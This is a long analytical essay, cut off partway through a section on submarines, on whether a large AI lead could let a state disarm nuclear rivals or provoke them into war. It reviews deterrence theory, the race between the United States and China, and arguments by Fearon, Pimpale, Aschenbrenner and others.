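# Would a decisive AI advantage push nuclear-armed rivals towards catastrophic war? The arguments from deterrence theory

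## What is the fear, and what would have to be true for it to come about?

For more than sixty years, the largest nuclear powers have each been able to start a nuclear war but not to win one. Some strategists think that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this standoff. They argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI might learn how to disarm its rivals or shield itself from their missiles, and that rivals who saw this coming might prefer to risk nuclear war at once rather than be helpless later. Other strategists answer that nuclear retaliation is very hard to prevent, so even a state far ahead in AI would have to be cautious with any rival that had a working arsenal. Both camps use concepts that Cold War strategists developed.

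### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading opponents from acting by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends above all on *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage that the attacker would not accept. When two states each have this capability against the other, strategists call the situation *mutual assured destruction*. A few dozen missiles that no enemy can find deter better than a thousand in the open, because the size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack.

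A *disarming first strike* would undo this arrangement. It aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them, and strategists also call it a counterforce strike or a "splendid" first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, gives a condition for when the attacker breaks even. Let π be the probability that the strike eliminates the rival's arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the loss the attacker incurs either way. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V must be at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π for the strike to be worthwhile.

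If we ignore I, then when π is 0.5 the attacker needs a prize worth as much as the harm it would suffer from retaliation. When π is 0.1, the prize has to be worth nine times that harm, and as π approaches zero no prize is large enough. When π is 0.9, a prize worth a ninth of the harm is enough. The formula treats a strike as all or nothing, which real strikes are not, but it shows why nuclear powers work so hard to keep π low.

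They do it by spreading their weapons over several kinds of carrier, each of which an attacker would have to defeat in a different way. Missile submarines are the hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that the attacker must search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar is of little use under water, and that a single boat that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Silos are easy to find, but it takes almost a direct hit to destroy the missile inside. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that silos also have the fastest reaction time of any launch platform.

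Russia and China also have mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles along roads and hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. Bombers survive by dispersing or staying in the air. The United States combines silos, submarines and bombers, known as the nuclear triad. Britain relies on submarines alone.

Many nuclear-armed states have a further safeguard called *launch on warning*. They plan to fire when their sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any warhead lands. This makes it much harder for a surprise attack to destroy missiles in their silos. It also leaves very little time to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

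### What would count as a decisive advantage

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, without suffering more harm than it would accept. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines the term more narrowly, as the ability to knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

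Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes being sure of winning from winning with few losses. A state might be almost certain to defeat a rival and still risk losing cities to the rival's few surviving warheads, so Delaney uses a separate term, "overwhelming strategic advantage", for victory with negligible losses. The phrase "at a cost it would accept" leaves open how much damage a government would tolerate, and much of the dispute is about this.

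Being much richer than a rival is not the same as having a decisive advantage. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet American leverage over Russia has firm limits, because Russia's leaders can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation over matters they care about enough. AI might widen such gaps in wealth enormously without taking that option away from the poorer country.

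Superiority in conventional war would not be enough either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known statement of the fear, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance might have a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, or drones that no army can stop. It could subdue many opponents, but nuclear deterrence would remain intact. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy.

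*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes what the lesser of these would look like. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and superintelligence means systems far better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that alone had AGI could expect to win proxy wars, since nuclear powers do not credibly threaten nuclear war over third countries. On Goldstein and Salib's account, if China won the race to AGI, the United States could probably not use its nuclear arsenal to deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

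### Three routes to a catastrophic war

A *doomsday-like dynamic* (not a standard term in strategy) is a situation in which at least one nuclear-armed state comes to prefer risking general nuclear war to waiting. An AI lead could cause this in three ways.

One is *preventive attack*, which a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker need not think the rival is planning anything soon. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for this kind of reason. In the AI case, the targets would be data centres, power supplies or training runs, and the attack might well begin as sabotage and lead to nuclear war only through escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of such sabotage would restrain everyone, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

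The leader can also have a preventive motive. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical mid-1950s in which the United States had a finished intercontinental missile while the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and the Soviets would have been strongly tempted to strike before the United States decided whether to attack.

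In a *pre-emptive attack*, by contrast, the attacker thinks its rival is about to strike. Some writers on AI use "pre-emptive" for both cases, but the difference matters because only a preventive attack can come outside a crisis. Strategists use the term *crisis stability* for how little either side would gain by striking first when war seems likely. It falls when a state thinks it must use its missiles or lose them, and falls further when the other side knows this.

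The last route is automatic retaliation. A government that fears losing its leaders or its communications in the first minutes of a war can arrange for its weapons to fire without them. Britain's submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which commanders open if they judge that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system designed to trigger retaliation if it detected that the national command had been destroyed.

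Goldstein and Salib expect that the prospect of an AI-armed rival could push more states to adopt measures that make them harder to disarm but also make accidental war more likely. Governments might give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or build systems that fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against this threat. A state that adopts such measures accepts a continuing risk of catastrophe because it considers the alternative worse.

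France, China, Britain and the United States have stated that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons (Horowitz, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* objects that the principle of keeping a human in the loop still lacks agreed definitions and an accountability mechanism. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit on AI, since automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

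### The argument in five premises

For an AI lead to end nuclear deterrence and drive a rival to war over it, five things would have to hold.

1. *An AI lead becomes a large military lead before rivals catch up.* Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct the reasoning. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress compounds, and a small gap between the leader and the rest widens instead of closing. The leader then sets the same systems to designing and producing weapons. Winter-Levy, speaking to 80,000 Hours, reduced the matter to two speeds: how fast AI progress turns into military advantage, and how fast the threatened states adapt.

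2. *That lead can remove a rival's ability to retaliate.* The leader could destroy the rival's arsenal, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or intercept the missiles in flight. An attacker that combined these methods would care about *leakage*, the share of retaliating warheads that gets through both the first strike and the missile defence. It would also care about the *cost-exchange ratio*: what the defender must spend to neutralise one more attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon costs its owner. (The "defender" in this ratio is whoever runs the missile defence, even if that state started the war.)

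3. *Rivals see it coming and believe it.* Delaney notes a tension here. If AI progress is very fast, the lagging state may notice too late to do anything, and if it is slow, a decisive advantage may never arise. He thinks that a span of months to years would probably give the laggard time to notice and respond.

4. *They expect the outcome to be about as bad as defeat in war.* A loss of markets or prestige would not be enough. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for what rivals would have to fear, namely that the leader would use its advantage to undermine their country's very survival. In Delaney's version, which takes China as the laggard, either the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power.

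5. *They judge that acting in time is better than waiting.* In an ordinary nuclear standoff waiting is safe, because the threat of retaliation preserves the status quo. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that a race to AGI offers no such comfort, since the loser ends up dominated and without a second strike. (The claim takes premise 2 for granted.) Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, adds in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the time left before a point of no return could be very short, or that leaders could perceive it so.

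Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that the military advantage from AI "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing a strategic monopoly could tempt rivals to attack. Pimpale argues that cheap AI engineering could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s.

The political scientist James Fearon, the leading doubter, argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that AI is unlikely to deliver either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. Lalwani and Winter-Levy, in the 80,000 Hours interview, concede that there could be dangerous periods but expect states to keep their second-strike capability. Members of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement" camp reject an earlier step in the argument, because they expect AI to automate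 much work without letting one state prevail over all others. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AGI could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

### Why a false belief could be enough

Premises 1 and 2 are about what machines and weapons can do, while the other three are about what leaders believe. Because leaders act on their beliefs, premise 3 can lead to a crisis even if premise 2 is false.

Suppose that state A leads in AI but state B's submarines are still safe from it. B's leaders hear that A has learned to track the submarines, and they have no way to check. They put their silos on launch on warning and send their mobile launchers out onto the roads. A's leaders know that they cannot disarm B, so they see no defensive reason for these moves and take them for preparations to attack. They raise their own alert level. A faulty sensor on either side could then start a war, even though A never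 learned to find B's submarines.

People who disagree about premise 2 largely agree that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if nobody can carry one out. Pimpale, who thinks such a strike may become feasible, expects governments to shorten decision times and rely on launch on warning well before anyone has built the systems for one. Fearon, who thinks a strike very unlikely to work, writes in the Perry World House volume that he worries less about a cold-blooded attempt than about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues write in their survey that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that as nuclear powers move closer to hair-trigger alert, they must take increasingly ambiguous signs of a preventive strike seriously.

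Rivals can also underestimate the threat they face. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate them. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Each of these doubts weakens the case for attacking.

Rivals might not notice a real advantage. They can see a state fill an ocean with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, but Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they might see nothing if the state's AI became much better at analysing the intelligence the state already collects. Premises 1 and 2 could then both be true, and rivals would still have no reason to attack because they wouldn't know about the advantage.

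## Why would an AI lead threaten a state that has nuclear weapons?

A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can already coexist with a much richer and better-armed rival, so an AI lead would have to do more than widen those gaps to threaten it. Premise 1 holds that the lead would become a large military advantage before anyone caught up. Premise 4 holds that rivals would expect the outcome to be about as bad as defeat in war. Either premise can be true without the other. For example, a lead might transform conventional warfare but still leave a nuclear-armed rival able to protect its own territory.

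### How months of lead could become decades

Aschenbrenner makes the case for premise 1 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His argument starts with AI systems that can do AI research. A country that has them can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night, and use their discoveries to build the next systems. In such an "intelligence explosion", he writes, a country only months ahead could have systems far above human ability while its rival's were still roughly at human level.

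The leader then uses these systems to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than ten years. In his scenario, robots also take over manual work and the economy grows by tens of percent a year, so the leader can build far more weapons as well as better ones.

Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 as its model for the military effect of a lead in superintelligence. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Situational Awareness estimates that a lead of one to three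 years in superintelligence would have a comparable effect.

If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, research runs ten times as fast, and a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at the old pace. The United States now has a lead of roughly six and a half months, which would equal only five or six years. For that lead to equal 20 years, research would have to run almost 40 times as fast as it did before. So the Gulf War comparison holds only if the lead is much longer than today's or research speeds up by much more than ten times.

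Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The war shows what a technological lead can do against conventional forces such as tanks, which is subnuclear dominance. To cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the leader would need another of the possible superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues list, such as a way of finding submarines and mobile launchers, or a missile shield that works. They include "unknown unknowns" because they regard superintelligence as a fast route to every later military invention rather than one new weapon. They compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

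A small lead might also produce a sudden advantage. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that many military operations contain traps, moves that look attractive until one has thought far enough ahead. If the catch in a plan only shows at the tenth step, a side that can plan eight steps ahead will fall into the trap, and a side that can plan twelve can set it on purpose. A little more computing power makes a large difference if it lets one side see the tenth step, and no difference otherwise. It is hard to say how many real campaigns such traps decide.

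The time it takes to turn an idea into a weapon counts against these arguments. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They worry that the United States could not adapt its deterrent fast enough if AI sped up an enemy's science. But slow construction also holds back the leader, whose designs are of little use until they are built. The delay hurts the defender more only when the new weapon can be made quickly, which is true of software but not of a worldwide network of sensors or interceptors.

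### How large is the lead, and does it last?

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, written in late 2026, puts China's best AI models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. Many commentators had concluded that China had caught up when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones in January 2025. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) put pressure on Chinese laboratories.

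*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not conflict with the other figures, because a 3 percent gap in scores can take half a year to close, and when the best models have nearly mastered a test, their scores on it are close even if the models differ widely on harder work.

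Copying explains much of why China stays so close. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in a bicycle race, where a rider just behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese laboratories distil American models, reuse efficiency gains that American firms have already proven, buy similar training data at lower cost and read published American research. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this, so copying cuts the lead by about half. Some of the leader's spending on progress therefore also helps its rival advance.

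This complicates premise 1, because a leader that kept its best systems secret would leave rivals less to copy, and its true lead would grow and become harder for outsiders to measure. If the lead grew to 13 or 14 months and research ran ten times as fast, it would equal about eleven years of military progress. That is still well short of the Gulf War gap, but twice what today's lead would equal at the same research speed.

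However, secrets are hard to keep. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, recall that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. He also thought China might outbuild the United States, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Delaney objects that China might be unable to compete even with the same models, because it has much less computing power. With a sixteenth of the chips, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

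Whether AI research has started to accelerate itself is harder to establish. If it had, and if small leads widen as Aschenbrenner expects, a country with 16 times the computing power should be pulling away, but so far the gap has stayed near half a year. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a rival that copies fast enough would speed up too. Also, when progress speeds up, a constant gap in months means a growing gap in ability. Even Ahmed's nine months would not prove self-acceleration, since export controls and the distillation crackdown could explain the change without it.

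In science more broadly, AI has produced striking results, but on a narrow set of problems. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the pace of 1994 to 2016, biologists would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does until the 2070s. They also cite nearly 400,000 new stable compounds that AI found when researchers were adding about 2,500 a year. Both problems have a clear measure of success, which many military problems lack. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warned that a country that made one would hide it. Three months later, Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case that AI speeds up science was getting stronger by the day, but that hardly anyone had measured the effect and nobody could reliably project it.

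### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually argue that the first country to get it will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must not come second. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that the advantage would be decisive, and conclude that an American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, giving them reason to sabotage or attack it. If the advantage would not be decisive, the United States could come second and survive, and the most urgent reason for racing disappears.

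One argument is that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrents. Espionage makes the American position worse, because rivals who can spy on the American project will keep pace with it, and rivals who can't may turn to force.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the race might not lead to war, and reject each of them. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat. The United States might hide its project, but so large an effort would show in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Rivals might not attack because they expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Even the winner could lose control of a system able to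 defeat whole armies. If the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if 10p > 1 + p, so p only has to be greater than one in nine.

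This argument depends almost entirely on valuing victory at 2. A government that expected to win alone, keep control of its system and avoid a war might value victory at 12, and would then do better to race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think such a government would be wrong.

The dilemma leaves out the many possible advantages between decisive and useless, including subnuclear dominance. Faster growth and better conventional forces are worth having, and a state could race for them without threatening a nuclear rival's survival. Katzke and Futerman partly allow for this by distinguishing a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage, which they do not oppose. The two may be hard to separate in practice, since both need the same data centres and much of the same research.

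They also assume that both governments are well informed about what superintelligence would do. But America's reason to race and China's reason to attack depend on what each country's own leaders believe. If Washington raced for economic growth and Beijing saw this as a bid for conquest, the two countries would risk war even if neither stood to gain a decisive advantage.

Another gap is the case in which the leader pulls ahead slowly. Katzke and Futerman think a slow lead is unlikely to become decisive, because the states falling behind would see it coming and could intervene early, and because gradual advances spread across borders. The evidence on copying supports the second reason, at least for China. The first reason is weaker, because a government can watch itself fall behind for years without war ever looking better than waiting. Delaney also notes that there is no definite point at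 which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

### From wrestling match to auction

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a large enough military advantage threatens a nuclear state's survival. Fearon disputes this in his chapter of the Perry World House volume. He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, not because of the size of the explosion. In earlier wars, a country that lost on the battlefield lost the means to hurt its opponent, but a nuclear-armed country can keep those means after such a defeat.

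Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A severe crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by raising the risk of nuclear escalation or by launching limited nuclear strikes, and a side that has lost every conventional battle can still raise its bid. How much each side has at stake therefore matters at least as much as its strength.

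A rough formula shows why an AI lead would change a state's willingness to risk nuclear war less than one might expect. Suppose a state would lose V by giving way and D in a nuclear war. If it weighs these losses coolly, it will accept a probability of war up to about V/D. V is tiny next to D for a state that merely wants a disputed island, but it may be nearly as large as D for a government facing conquest and overthrow, which will then accept almost any risk. Drone swarms and automated factories do not reduce the damage a nuclear war would do to their owner, and great wealth may increase it, since a rich country has more to lose. AI would change this calculation if it lowered the attacker's D, which is the purpose of a disarming strike or a missile shield.

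Fearon's example is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined great power without another great power as an ally. Today, North Korea's nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not stopped its weapons programme. Fearon's reasoning implies that invading North Korea would be no safer if AI made the United States ten times richer.

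The example is imperfect because, as Fearon mentions, Seoul is within easy reach of a conventional missile barrage, so North Korea could punish its enemies without nuclear weapons. But it does show that an enormous gap in wealth and conventional forces can persist for decades without giving the stronger side control over a small nuclear state.

### What could AI not do?

A natural reply to Fearon is that a superintelligence would find some way around the problem. In the Perry World House volume, he calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI could seize control of a country's nuclear command network, he argues, the country could cut the network off from all others. He has no answer to an AI that could then brainwash the people who run the network, but he doubts that nuclear weapons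 would be among the five most pressing problems in such a world.

He objects that policy argument becomes impossible if writers may assume any ability that physics permits. Threats would be endless, with no defence against any of them. The only rational course would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to develop such AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with godlike powers.

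Fearon therefore asks what superintelligence could *not* do, and admits that his answers give only loose bounds. One limit is the laws of physics, since no AI will travel faster than light. Another is randomisation. If a general picks a route by tossing coins in private, no enemy can predict it, at least until the order goes out. This protects plans better than objects, because an enemy may still be able to detect a submarine whose course was chosen at random.

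An AI also cannot predict whether two countries will be at war in a given year, however intelligent it is, because the outcome depends on too many hidden interactions. Fearon thinks that the outcome of a disarming strike cannot be predicted either, since thousands of steps must go right together and nobody can rehearse them against a real enemy. Simulations could help, but the attacker would struggle to tell whether they were accurate or badly misleading.

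Organisation is the limit that bears most directly on premise 1. Even a well-designed drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and keep information from one another. Fearon suspects that the country that gains most militarily from AI may be the one that uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient, and he thinks this will depend more on government and society than on the AI. Aschenbrenner would answer that robot factories need no cooperation from workers. But people must still approve the factories, provide land and power, and fit what they make into an army, so automation would weaken this limit without removing it.

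Physics is the firmest of Fearon's bounds, but it rules out very little that matters here. The organisational bound rules out more, but only for a time, which depends on how much of the work governments are willing to hand over to AI.

### Does a deterrent only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts most of what Fearon says about today's arsenals but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that no state is likely to be certain enough of a disarming strike to attempt one. But deterrence then only gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to develop better submarines, new kinds of warhead or AI of its own. On this view, a nuclear state with no AI industry cannot keep renewing its deterrent, and will eventually succumb to a mixture of advanced technology and economic exhaustion.

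The answer therefore differs between countries. For China, the essay's answer is "probably not", despite China's smaller arsenal, because the country has its own AI industry. Uncertainty about a first strike would give China time to improve its forces, those improvements would give it more time, and so on until new technology arrived more slowly. Generous and colleagues similarly think that constant innovation could probably always preserve some way to do unacceptable damage in retaliation, but at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

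Russia has a huge and varied nuclear arsenal but almost no capacity to compete in AI. Unless another country supplied it with chips and models, its economy and army would become obsolete while its nuclear weapons remained. The smaller nuclear powers would be even worse off. Fearon uses North Korea to show how secure a poor nuclear state can be, but the essay also describes it as a country that China can influence through its coal and food imports.

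The essay's historical precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed without being defeated in war, partly because of the cost of an arms race with a richer rival. Nuclear weapons did not save the Soviet state, but Russia inherited the arsenal, and no other country has tried to conquer it in more than thirty years. A country can lose an empire and its place in the world economy while its warheads still protect it from conquest. Premise 4 requires that its leaders consider this outcome as bad as defeat in war. Whether they would depends on whether they care more about the country's survival or its rank.

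Delaney counts either loss as near-total disempowerment, and estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to be disempowered in this way if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Some American statements would encourage that expectation. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to seek "robust military superiority" that might lead to an "eternal 1991". Beijing and Moscow associate 1991 with the end of the Soviet Union. However, Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

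### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A state that won't risk attacking a nuclear rival outright can still wear it down by "salami-slicing", making a series of demands that are each too small to justify nuclear war. In an example from *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States uses its AI lead to build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan and uses sophisticated propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would be unwinnable. Deniable automated attacks could also slow a rival's industry and military research, so the leader's advantage compounds.

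The V/D rule shows why this can work. To keep a tenth of everything it values, a government should accept at most a tenth of the risk it would accept to keep the whole. Judged one at a time, ten such demands would never justify a desperate response, but conceding all ten would leave the government with nothing it values. A far-sighted government would foresee this and resist the first demand, which makes the tactic dangerous for the side using it. As the essay concedes, no one can tell in advance which demand will be one too many, and a leader's pride or fear of a coup may decide it. The essay predicts that AI could persuade an unaided leader of a great deal, but much less if the leader had trustworthy AI advisers.

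Under the *stability-instability paradox*, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965, a secure nuclear balance makes limited violence seem safer because each side is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war. The usual example is the Kargil conflict of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. By the same logic, an AI lead would still matter a great deal in every dispute below the nuclear threshold, even if the rival's second-strike capability survived intact. The leader would have most to gain in these disputes, and the more firmly it believed in nuclear stability, the freer it would feel to use its advantage.

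How much a state would gain from an AI lead is uncertain. Fearon writes in the Perry World House volume that early users of AI on the battlefield may be able to seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he guesses that once several states have such tools, the tools will favour the defender, because attackers must cross open ground exposed to better sensors and more accurate fire. Hacking could also favour the defender, since a general who suspects the enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated plan.

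The weaker state can also make limited wars look unsafe. It can move nuclear weapons close to the disputed territory, or announce that it will use them early, as NATO did in the Cold War when it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe. Few opponents would believe such a threat over something as small as an uninhabited island, but they might believe it over Taiwan. The further a nuclear power fell behind in conventional strength, the more of its interests it would have to defend this way.

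## Could AI let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces?

Fearon's auction favours a weaker country only while it has missiles to threaten with. Premise 2 is that a large AI lead could take those missiles away. Pimpale makes the most detailed case for this, without assuming the unlimited powers that Fearon complains about. In his scenario, the leading country builds sensors, missiles and interceptors of kinds that engineers already understand, but in numbers that no government has been able to afford.

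### Six requirements for a disarming strike

On Pimpale's account, an attacker has to do six things at once:

1. Stop the victim from launching on warning, either with weapons that arrive very quickly or by disrupting the warning system.
2. Find and destroy the missile submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos.
5. Shoot down whatever missiles survive.
6. Overcome the "nuclear taboo", the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons even when they expect to win.

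Pimpale thinks cost, not physics, has kept these out of reach. He expects AI to make three of them much easier: finding submarines, intercepting surviving missiles and overcoming the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He also expects mobile launchers and warning systems to become more vulnerable.

### Cheaper weapons rather than new ones

Much of the price of a satellite or missile comes from engineering, testing, contracts and paperwork. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He argues that if AI did the mental work, military hardware could cost a tenth as much by the mid-2030s, even with no progress in robotics.

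Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration takes 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on production, including technicians' wages, materials and parts. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have to pay for production, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would have to become much cheaper too. AI would reduce some production costs, because factories also employ engineers and the price of parts includes the supplier's own research. But Pimpale names mass production as the largest technical uncertainty, since much of the necessary know-how exists only in the heads of the people who do the work.

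Pimpale's longer study is set between 2032 and 2038. AI has kept improving at about its recent pace and can do most programming and almost all routine office work, but it need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead of the other. Russia has almost no AI industry and appears only as a possible victim. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years before it could strike.

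Pimpale does not say how large a lead is sufficient, though his estimate depends heavily on it. A rival that stayed about seven months behind, where he puts China today, would have the same cheap engineering long before the leader finished building. He expects the gap to widen once governments treat AI research as a military secret and AI systems help to develop their successors. If it did not widen, the two to five years in his estimate would give the rival time to catch up.

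### An older argument about accuracy

Strategists worried about disarming strikes long before modern AI. According to Pimpale, a secret American study found in 1983 that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived the argument in 2006 in "The End of MAD?". They described a surprise American attack, with 799 targets and 2,890 warheads, on Russia while its forces were at a low level of alert. In their scenario the attack succeeds, partly because they doubted that Russia's leaders could assess a warning and order a launch in time.

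In 2017 Lieber and Press pointed to two longer-term trends, in sensing and in missile accuracy. They expected better sonar, data analysis and underwater drones to favour whoever is hunting submarines. Some short- and medium-range missiles already land within about 50 metres of their targets. If intercontinental missiles became as accurate, an attacker could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and kill far fewer civilians. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks that very accurate missiles could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which some leaders might find thinkable. His case is largely the same as Lieber and Press's, with an added argument about cost.

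The 2006 scenario is out of date. Russia was still recovering from the Soviet collapse then, and it has since improved its defences. Even Pimpale, who finds the general approach plausible, doubts that the United States could prepare so many submarines and bombers without Russia noticing. Once Russia noticed, it would raise its alert level, and the scenario would no longer apply. Tom Stefanick, in a 2025 study of submarine detection, disagrees with Lieber and Press about sensing. He expects both submarines and the forces hunting them to improve over the next 20 years, but he expects submarines to gain more.

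The low death toll is also doubtful. Even an accurate attacker can rely on small warheads only if it knows where the target is. If a launcher could be anywhere along a stretch of road, the attacker must cover the whole area with large explosions, which raises the death toll.

### Submarines

Sound is the main way to find a submarine, but the ocean distorts it, and growing ship traffic adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours.

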